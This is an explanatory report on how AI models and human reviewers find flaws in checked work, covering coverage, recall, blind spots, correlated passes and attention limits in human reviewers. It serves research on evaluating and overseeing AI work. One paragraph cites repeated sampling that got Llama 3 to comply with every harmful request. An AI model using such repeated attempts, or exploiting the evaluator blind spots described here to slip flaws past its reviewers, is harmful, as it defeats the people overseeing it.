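# Breadth and depth in AI evaluation: what exhaustive checking catches and what it misses

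## What breadth and depth mean when work is checked

Peer review, code review, fact-checking and software testing are all searches for flaws in finished work. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model or an ordinary program. Breadth is how much of the work an evaluator examines, against how many criteria, and how many times. Depth is how subtle a flaw it can recognise in the parts it examines, which depends on how well it understands them.

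Suppose an AI model has written an eighty-page report of a drug trial. The model under review is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The report has exactly two flaws. The first is on page 71, in an appendix that derives a correction to the results, where a minus sign appears although the line above calls for a plus. The second affects the whole analysis, which assumes that patients who left the trial early were like those who stayed, when most of those who left did so because the drug made them ill.

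Two evaluators check the report. A senior statistician with a free afternoon reads the thirty pages of main text closely but doesn't get to the appendices. A small, cheap AI model goes through all eighty pages a passage at a time and compares each equation with the one before it. It runs inside a harness, a program that splits the work, supplies context and collects the findings. The statistician may well ask why a fifth of the patients dropped out, but has no chance of finding the problem on page 71. The small model has a fair chance of finding it, but will probably miss the dropout assumption, because every passage that relies on the assumption makes sense by itself.

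The wrong sign is a local flaw, meaning that an evaluator can recognise it from one small part of the work. The dropout assumption is a non-local flaw, which an evaluator can recognise only by considering distant parts of the work together or by checking the work against outside facts. A local flaw can still be hard to recognise, as when a single line misapplies a theorem in a way that only a specialist would notice. Finding a non-local flaw doesn't always take depth. If page 9 gives 412 patients and page 66 gives 421, anyone who looks at both pages together will see the mismatch, and the difficulty is in bringing those two pages together.

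Four terms describe how the two evaluators did. Coverage is the share of the work that an evaluator examined. The statistician examined 30 of the 80 pages, or about 38%, and the small model examined 100%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that an evaluator reports. Each evaluator reported one of the two flaws, so both have a recall of 50%, even though the model examined every page. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that is not there. Precision is the share of an evaluator's reports that are real flaws. If the model made ten reports and only the one about page 71 was right, its precision is 10%, and someone has to read nine false alarms.

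A pass is one complete run of an evaluator over the work. A second pass helps if the first missed page 71 by bad luck. It does little for a blind spot, a kind of flaw that the evaluator almost never notices however often it looks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose AI models over each paper three times. The repeat runs found no additional errors, though Litvak did not vary the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Pooling the reports of different systems raised the total from 71 errors for the best single system to 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Like the dropout assumption, an omission does not appear in any passage.

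The division of labour between the statistician and the small model is a tendency, and measurements of it are less clear-cut than the example. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Their best configuration caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47.3% of slips inside equations, the class that includes wrong signs. The experimental errors were edits to single paragraphs, such as a claim that a p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence, which an evaluator can spot without reading the rest of the paper. None was an assumption running through a whole study, so the result only appears to reverse the example. Four smaller models caught an average of 45.4% of wrong signs and operators when they read a paper in one go and 56.1% when they read it passage by passage, so closer reading helped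 but still missed more than four in ten.

Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with those of the official human reviewers on 70 machine learning papers. The humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole. This partly fits the picture of the statistician, but many of those comments were about novelty or scope, and calling a paper unoriginal doesn't identify a false assumption in it.

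### Three comparisons

The question of whether AI evaluators are "good enough" can mean at least three things: whether an AI finds more than a human reviewer, whether a weak AI can evaluate as well as a strong one, or whether a weak evaluator can catch the flaws of a policy smarter than itself. A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others.

Comparing an AI with a human reviewer requires giving both the same work, knowing the flaws in it, and counting the false alarms. Without that count, a machine that objected to every paragraph would win. The human also needs a realistic amount of time, because a review done in an afternoon differs from one done over two weeks. Litvak's benchmark uses papers with known errors, but it has no human reviewers and doesn't count false alarms. Its best system, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors,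 and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) fills part of the gap with a design that uses four copies of every paper. One copy is left clean to measure false alarms. The other three each contain four planted errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general content. Across these three copies, each type of error appears once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. This grading helps test depth, because an evaluator that has only breadth should do well on the blatant errors and worse on the subtle ones. However, even the clean copy has the published paper's own flaws, and as Nguyen and colleagues point out, only an expert can tell whether a comment on an untouched passage is a false alarm or identifies a real flaw.

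Comparing weak and strong AI evaluators requires a different experiment, in which the model changes while the papers and the harness stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same passage-by-passage harness, and recall ranged from 33.0% for the weakest to 71.6% for the strongest. They also kept the model fixed and changed the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, caught 31.0% of the planted errors when it read each paper in one go and 55.8% when it worked through the passages. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% in one go. The added breadth therefore brought the cheaper model close to a much stronger one, but the gap widened again when the stronger model used the same harness.

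Results are hard to interpret when two review systems differ in both the model they use and how they organise the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, using a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size). A rival system using a model with 397 billion parameters found 21%. Because the two systems also organise the review differently, these results don't show that the smaller model is the deeper evaluator. Some of the errors ProReviewer missed were in its working notes but not in its final review. They still count as misses because recall measures what an evaluator reports.

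The comparison between a weak evaluator and a stronger policy is the hardest to test, and it matters most if AI systems come to write work that no available reviewer could have written. Testing it requires flaws that the policy made by itself, and a way of knowing about them that does not depend on the evaluator, such as an expert with far more time or a program that fails when run. Planted errors are a poor substitute because someone adds them to a finished paper, whereas the flaws in a strong author's work are ones the author missed. Litvak concedes that nobody knows how well the planted errors match natural ones. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that the AI model that wrote their errors may have tended towards mistakes that AI reviewers readily notice.

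### Why a smarter author still leaves flaws in plain sight

An evaluator less able than the policy can still help it, but may be almost no help with the dropout assumption. If the policy is better at reasoning about drug trials and still made the assumption, a weaker evaluator will probably make it too.

The wrong sign on page 71 is different, because the policy can carry a sign through a derivation and did so correctly on every other line of the appendix. An author that makes one mistake per thousand lines will make about five in five thousand, and each may be obvious to a reader who could never have written the other 4,995 lines.

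Even very strong authors can make an error in one place that invalidates everything built on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with purported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

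Another reason is that an author with limited time or computation will sensibly put most of it into the central argument and leave the rest for the appendix. An evaluator can put as much effort into checking page 71 as the author put into writing the whole appendix. A policy that writes from start to finish may also never go back to revise page 71.

Some evidence suggests that a second look is useful in itself. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that shares its underlying model with Codex, the company's code-writing system. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. A change does not prove that there was a real flaw,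 since an author may accept a suggestion that is only a matter of taste. But where the flaw was real, the reviewer found it without a more capable model, using a fresh task, training for that task and tools to run the code.

The evaluator's job is also easier in one respect, because the author has to get every line right, while an evaluator is useful if it finds one wrong line. To write page 71, the policy had to choose a way of setting up the correction and then find the steps, but an evaluator can see the wrong sign using the line above and a rule of algebra. Trębacz and colleagues likewise argue that writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks. They tested this by cutting the reviewer's budget to a small fraction of what the code generator had used, and the reviewer still found a large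 share of the serious issues already on record.

That result is limited evidence about breadth and depth. The test set held only issues that people had already identified, so a flaw too subtle for those people could not appear in it. Recall also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. Because the generator and the reviewer were the same model, the experiment shows what happens when an evaluator makes less effort than the policy, but not what happens when it is less able.

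The job is easier only when the goal is to find a flaw. To certify that the drug report has no flaws, an evaluator has to work through every line, as the author did, and think of every way the study as a whole might be mistaken. No rule of algebra can test the dropout assumption. The evaluator would have to suspect it, then search the tables and the medical literature for the reason patients left.

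### More work than people can read

These questions would be less pressing if a good statistician could read everything, but in software there is already too much to read. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The cumulative effect of AI tools, including autonomous coding agents, was a 180% rise in commits (saved changes to code), a 50% rise in projects and only a 30% rise in releases. They attribute the smaller increases to human work later in the process, which AI has not sped up as much.

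*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those surveyed, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the answer, but the finding agrees with what Demirer and colleagues saw in the activity data.

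In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz argued that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it, and called the region where it does not the "oh no zone". Many organisations have responded by having AI review the code too. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. An evaluator in that position has no more depth than the policy it checks, so it can catch errors only by looking again, looking longer or looking at more.

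## When many weak looks beat one strong look

An evaluator that reads everything but often misses problems can catch more than one that reads a small part carefully. Search and rescue planners use a simple calculation that also shows when this is true for evaluators. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains that searchers have to look in the right place and also notice the object when they pass it. The chance of success is therefore the chance that the object is in the searched area, multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it is there.

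For a flaw in a piece of work, let c be the evaluator's coverage and p the chance that it notices the flaw in a part it examines. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any part, one pass catches it with probability c × p. A second pass over the same parts gives another chance. If the two passes are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't change the odds on the other, both will miss a flaw in those parts with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n passes, the chance of at least one catch is

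c × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

In the Coast Guard's worked example, there is a 75% chance that the object is in the search area, and two searches of that area have detection chances of 60% and 70%. If the object is there, both searches miss it 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so the overall chance of finding it is 0.75 × 0.88 = 66%.

### Two hundred passages and one flaw

Suppose a document has 200 passages and one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of them. An expert has time to read 40 passages (20%) and notices the flaw 90% of the time when reading the passage that contains it, so the expert catches it 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A cheap AI model notices the flaw only 40% of the time when reading that passage, but it reads all 200, so it catches the flaw 40% of the time after one pass, 64% after two and 78% after three.

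More depth would hardly help the expert, since even a perfect reader of 40 passages would catch the flaw only 20% of the time. Reading the same 40 passages twice would raise the expert's chance from 18% to 19.8%, while reading 40 new ones would raise it to 36%. If the first reading turns up nothing, there is about a 98% chance that the flaw is in the 160 unread passages. The Coast Guard similarly advises its planners that when the estimated chance of success is already high and nobody has found anything, the searchers may be in the wrong place.

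To do better than three passes of the cheap model, the expert needs to check at least 175 of the 200 passages, because 0.784 / 0.9 is about 87%. To do better than a single pass, 89 passages are enough.

The expert could also win by choosing the right passages to examine. Strictly, c is the chance that the flawed passage is among those examined, which equals the share of passages examined only if the flaw is no more likely to be in those passages than in the others. An expert whose 40 passages included the flawed one 87% of the time would match the three passes. A statistician who knows which step of a drug trial usually goes wrong may be able to choose that well, but an expert is much less likely to do so when the flaw is a stray minus sign in an appendix.

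This comparison leaves out cost. The cheap model reads 600 passages in three passes while the expert reads 40, so on equal budgets each of its readings must cost at most a fifteenth as much as an expert reading. A small model easily meets that condition against a human specialist, but not always against a larger model. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models at finding known security flaws. Their listed input prices ranged from $0.03 to $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.50 for the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, and only five of the ten were at least fifteen times cheaper.

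### The ceiling that blind spots set

So far the cheap model has had the same 40% chance of catching each flaw. Suppose instead that 40% is an average, and that the model notices half of all flaws 80% of the time and never notices the other half. One pass still catches 40%. Three passes catch 99% of the noticeable half and none of the rest, so the total is just under 50%, not 78%, and a hundred passes would still catch only 50%.

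In general, if b is the share of flaws that are blind spots, no number of passes can raise the chance of catching a flaw above c × (1 − b). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the equivalent result for AI models that attempt a problem repeatedly. It also proves that if p varies at all, even without true blind spots, the result of two or more attempts is lower than what the simple formula gives for the average p.

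This is because each miss makes it more likely that the flaw is in a blind spot. The odds of that are even before the first pass, 5 to 1 after one miss, and 25 to 1 after two. The second pass therefore catches only 13% of the flaws that the first one missed, and the third catches only 3% of those still left.

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) considered the chance that a checking procedure misses a given fault, or its miss chance. They proved that the probability of two passes both missing a randomly chosen fault is the square of the average miss chance plus the variance of the miss chance across faults. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. For the cheap model with blind spots, the average miss chance is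 0.6 and the variance is 0.16, so two passes miss 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, or 52% of flaws.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI auditor read 110 short programs that had passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. It flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. If all the flaws had been equally noticeable, eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%.

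Some apparent blind spots come mostly from the specification or the harness rather than from the evaluator's lack of depth. In Dong's study, none of the three kinds of AI auditor flagged 57 of the 110 programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those, the specification did not settle what the program should do in the case the hidden tests examined. Even a much deeper evaluator could only have guessed the behavior those tests required. The harness can also create a blind spot by never showing the model two conflicting pages together.

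Adding a different evaluator can raise the maximum share of flaws caught. Suppose a second cheap model notices 80% of the flaws in the first one's blind spot and none of the others. Two passes by either model catch 48% of all flaws, but one pass by each catches 80%, which is more than the 64% that two independent passes would catch if every flaw had a 40% chance of being caught on each pass. Littlewood and colleagues prove that two procedures catch more faults than independence would predict whenever the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

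Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another. From these rates, they calculated that two code readings would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%, but one of each only 17.9%. In the first program the advantage was smaller, with one of each leaving 19.9% and two code readings 23.5%. Sixteen faults are a small sample, and the figures for pairs were calculated from individual results rather than observed.

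### How many independent looks

Passes can also fail to be independent because they are nearly identical. One of the auditors in Dong's study ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Across eight readings, its verdict varied on only 3 of the 110 faulty programs, and the seven extra readings raised the share it flagged by only 1.8 percentage points.

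Survey statisticians have a measure for this kind of redundancy. Ten people from one household tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from them than from ten strangers. If ρ is the correlation between any two looks, from 0 for independent looks to 1 for identical ones, then n looks are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent looks. This is the effective number of looks, and as n grows it approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten looks are worth 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of looks is worth more than ten. Correlation among AI models can be much higher than that: Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

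Bay and Yearick stress that the formula is exact only for calculating how precisely repeated looks measure an average success rate. It doesn't give the chance of catching a flaw at least once, because that depends on how p varies from flaw to flaw. Two cheap models can show the difference. The first is the one with blind spots, whose passes have a correlation of 0.67 across flaws, so three passes are worth 1.3 looks and no number of passes is worth more than 1.5. The second has the same average p of 0.4 and the same correlation, but its p varies smoothly between 0 and 1 (following a beta distribution), so many flaws are very hard for it but none is impossible.

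The two models have the same effective number of looks at any number of passes. After three passes they have caught nearly the same share of flaws, 50% and 52%. But after a hundred passes the first is still at 50%, while the second has reached 76%. A low effective number suggests that repetition is adding little, but it doesn't show whether the share of flaws caught has a ceiling.

### Why the gains from repetition slow down

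Most research on repetition concerns models that attempt a task many times and succeed if any attempt is right. The same mathematics applies to checking, where finding a flaw is the task and each pass is an attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that success at mathematics and coding problems grows in a regular pattern with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes this pattern with a formula in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate is roughly a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When the success rate is high, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate, so failures follow a power law, and each doubling of the attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining failures.

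This is surprising, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall much faster. If a model solves a problem half the time, its chance of failing every attempt halves with each extra attempt, rather than with each doubling of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had used to test whether repeated attempts could get past a model's safeguards. The failure rate on each individual problem or request did fall exponentially.

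The power law comes from averaging over problems that vary widely in difficulty. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, the average p would be the same, but only 0.2% of problems would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

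If f(p) is the density of problems at each value of p, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p) over all p from 0 to 1. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which is tiny unless p is near 0, so the average depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, where C is a constant, substituting z = pk gives a failure rate of about C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ(b) is another constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law this way, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had earlier obtained it from a beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can arise only if the density has this shape near zero.

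The exponent b therefore depends on how many very hard problems there are, and a small b means slow progress. For the cheap model whose p varied smoothly, b is 0.2, so halving the missed flaws takes 32 times as many passes. There is no power law without a tail of very hard problems. Attackers got one version of Meta's Llama 3 to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and their success rate rose faster than any power law.

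A true blind spot and a very small p look the same in any experiment of limited length. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that data from n attempts per problem generally can't determine the exact success rate for more than n attempts, only a range, however many problems are tested. They reanalysed data from Brown and colleagues as though there had been only 16 attempts per problem. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that fit the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. In one set of 140 programming problems, the model had failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of them. It may be unable to solve some of those and may need 50,000 attempts to solve others.

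With only three passes, the distinction hardly matters, because a flaw that each pass has a 1% chance of catching escapes all three 97% of the time. It matters more when choosing between further passes and a different evaluator. In Dong's study, 57 programs went unflagged in 20 readings. When the total rose to 40 readings by six kinds of auditor, 32 remained unflagged, so at least 25 of the 57 could be flagged by some model.

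An estimate of the total number of flaws based on the overlap between two passes is too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate an animal population by capturing, marking and recapturing. If each pass finds 40 flaws and 16 of them are the same, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 16 = 100. That is right if there are 100 flaws and each has a p of 0.4. If half of the 100 are blind spots and the other half have a p of 0.8, each pass still finds about 40, but about 32 are the same and the estimate is 50, which leaves out all the blind spots. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that unequal chances of capture make the classical estimates too low, and that dependence between the two lists is a known cause of failure.

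### Repeated passes also repeat false alarms

Suppose both readers of the 200-passage document raise a false alarm on 2% of the sound passages they read. The cheap model then produces about four false alarms per pass, or twelve in three passes, for at most one real flaw. Each further pass is less likely to make a new catch but produces almost as many false alarms. If p is again 0.4 for every flaw, the tenth pass raises the chance of a catch by only 0.4 percentage points and produces about four more false alarms.

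| Evaluator and rule | Chance of catching the flaw | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 40 passages, one pass | 18% | 0.8 |
| Cheap model, 200 passages, one pass | 40% | 4 |
| Cheap model, three passes, report every flag | 78% | 12 |
| Cheap model, three passes, report only passages flagged at least twice | 35% | 0.2 |
| Cheap model, ten passes, report every flag | 99% | 40 |

Requiring two flags out of three removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also makes the cheap model less likely to catch an error than a single pass would. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are independent. If the model misreads the same error-free passage every time, voting won't remove the false alarm.

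More passes also can't fix a majority vote when p is below one half. With a hundred passes, the chance that more than half flag the flaw is less than 2%. Bay and Yearick describe the same effect in models that choose among their own answers. More attempts make a right answer more likely to appear somewhere, but a vote picks the most common answer, whether or not it is right. The 78% is therefore useful only if someone can tell the one real flaw from the twelve false alarms.

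### What a fair experiment has to measure

An experiment that compares a broad, weak evaluator with a narrow, strong one has to record which parts each examined and how the strong one chose its parts. Many benchmarks remove differences in what the evaluators examine. Simecek and colleagues, for example, gave every model the files that contained the flaw, so their results provide a good deal of evidence about p but little about whether a model would have looked in those files.

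Researchers need to report recall for each flaw over several passes, including how many flaws the evaluator caught every time, sometimes and never. An average recall of 40% could come from an evaluator that will reach 78% in three passes or from one that will stop at 50%. Researchers should also test two evaluators that might be used together on the same flaws, because the benefit of combining them depends on whether they miss the same ones.

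Detections and false alarms have to be counted at the same threshold for reporting a flaw. Dong compared the main auditor with a stronger model over eight readings each. When only objections serious enough to block a program counted, the stronger model flagged 4 of the 110 faulty programs and the main auditor flagged 33. When every objection counted, the stronger model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while the main auditor flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at recognising flaws, because their false alarm rates differed in both. The two models also ran at different temperature settings, so their repeated readings were not equally varied.

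Test materials can have unnoticed flaws, just as published papers can. In a separate test, Dong gave an AI auditor 74 scientific reports that were supposed to be free of errors, and it flagged 12. On inspection, 8 of the 12 had real defects, accidentally introduced when the test was built.

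## Where human reviewers run out of attention

A real reviewer's chance of noticing a flaw, p, tends to fall as they speed up, as they get further into the work and as flaws become rarer, so p is usually lower when the same person checks more. The 200-passage example left out this decline by keeping the expert's p at 90% from the first passage to the fortieth.

### Reading speed and reading order

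AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which 50 developers checked 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. The article advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that anyone going faster than 1,000 isn't really looking at the code. At 400 lines an hour, reading all 3.2 million lines once would take 8,000 hours, or 160 hours for each developer.

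These limits are rough. The analysis came from the company that sells the review software, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Developers may also read quickly when a change is simple and has few defects, which would produce the same pattern even if reading quickly didn't make them miss more.

An experiment on reading order avoids that problem, because the researchers planted the bugs. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, with one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped those two files for about half the developers. One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. 34 of 56 developers (61%) found it when its file came first, and 18 of 50 (36%) found it when its file came last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which sends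 the program into the wrong branch. Developers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The five files had at most 315 lines in total, so attention fell even within the Cisco article's 400-line maximum. A reviewer can cover every file and still read the last one less carefully. Most of the developers didn't think a file's position had affected them.

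In everyday work, file order seems to have a smaller effect on bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. The share of files that later appeared in a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This measure is crude, since more than half of all files count as buggy. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of file at the end. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. Either the comments did little to prevent bugs, or reviewers commented most on the files that were already the riskiest.

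### When flaws are rare

The better the work, the more easily a reviewer misses the flaws that remain. Psychologists call the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the low-prevalence effect. They study it in visual search experiments, where people look through hundreds of displays for a target, such as a letter T among Ls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in the experiment that first drew attention to the problem, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

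For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed an average of 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the radiologists were clearly able to see them. Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment.

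*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much less willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no significant difference from novices. In this report's terms, reviewers keep the same depth but demand more evidence before reporting anything. This is often sensible, because a doubtful sign is more likely to be nothing when flaws are rare, and it also reduces false alarms. The pooled estimate of this shift may be too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects. The shift was also larger when people were told after every display whether they had been right, and reviewers seldom get such feedback at work.

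Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each and asked them, after a quarter of the displays, whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in most of the analyses.

A related problem is vigilance decline, in which people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly and vanish, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A page of code also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back. The Cisco article recommends stopping after an hour, but it derives this limit mainly from its limits on size and speed, and it gives no detection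 rates for successive hours. The evidence that reviewers of documents and code get worse with time is therefore weaker than the evidence about file position.

### Planted security flaws

Reviewers miss some flaws for reasons that have little to do with the amount of work. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 developers a code change of about 140 lines that failed to check what a user typed in. In one version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is described in security textbooks. In the other version, an employee could "buy" a negative number of vacation days and receive money for them. Developers could have detected either flaw from the code on the screen, but 52 of 80 (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%)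 noticed that the program accepted negative numbers.

Reviewers can also miss a familiar kind of flaw because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two security flaws in a code change that 150 developers reviewed. One wrote sensitive data into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Of 33 developers with no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second.

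Developers were randomly assigned to receive the request, so the two groups presumably had similar knowledge. Many developers in the first group could probably have recognised the flaws but were checking for other things, such as whether the code was readable. This is a limit on breadth, which includes the number of criteria a reviewer applies as well as the number of lines they check.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

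People who check an AI's work often start out expecting it to be correct. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this expectation affects their checking. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions with two possible answers each, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants rated how likely each answer was, read an answer written by GPT-4 and rated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final rating. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

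GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants without research questions finished with 74% right, and those with them finished with 73%. After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the 12 wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less.

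Finding nothing against an answer can be a good reason to trust it more, but only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Over many wrong answers, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would lose confidence on average, but the participants gained confidence. One explained that no information had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the AI must be correct. Their searches were also not very likely to expose a mistake. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Twelve wrong answers are a small sample, and Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker when experts do the checking.

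Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who got it wrong. The researchers suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That can raise the score without any real checking, and it stops helping once the chatbot can answer every question the person can.

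### Choosing where to look

Reading selectively can be a skill as well as a failure of attention. In one session of a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists read 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in about three hours. They averaged less than two minutes per case, each with at least four images, and still found 88% of the cancers.

Experiments also show that people can find more rare targets without examining more items. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra displays with known targets into a search task and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then found more of the rare targets in the rest of the task. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more items than before, but looked more often at items resembling the target they had practised on. In the formula, practice raised c, the chance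 that the target was among the items examined. The benefit depended on how closely the practice targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the practice displays.

Programmers also choose where to look. In one eye-tracking study that Fregnan and colleagues review, developers spent the longest on calls to other functions. In an earlier one, they gave most weight to method signatures, the lines that state a function's name and inputs. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% of code reviewers departed from the alphabetical order of files, often starting with the largest changes or the tests. These are plausible places to find bugs, but the studies recorded where people looked, not whether looking there helped them find more. None of them reports how often an expert's chosen passages include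 the flawed one, which is needed to compare the expert with the cheap model that reads all 200 passages.

Selective reviewers can miss problems by stopping too soon. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and overlooks a second, perhaps in the other breast. Fregnan and colleagues looked for the same effect in the developers they studied and found no sign that spotting one bug changed the chance of spotting the other.

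A checklist is meant to stop readers from being too selective, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the experiment with the MD5 flaw, Braz and colleagues gave some developers a security checklist as well as the request to look for security problems:

| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
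| The same, with a general security checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a short checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

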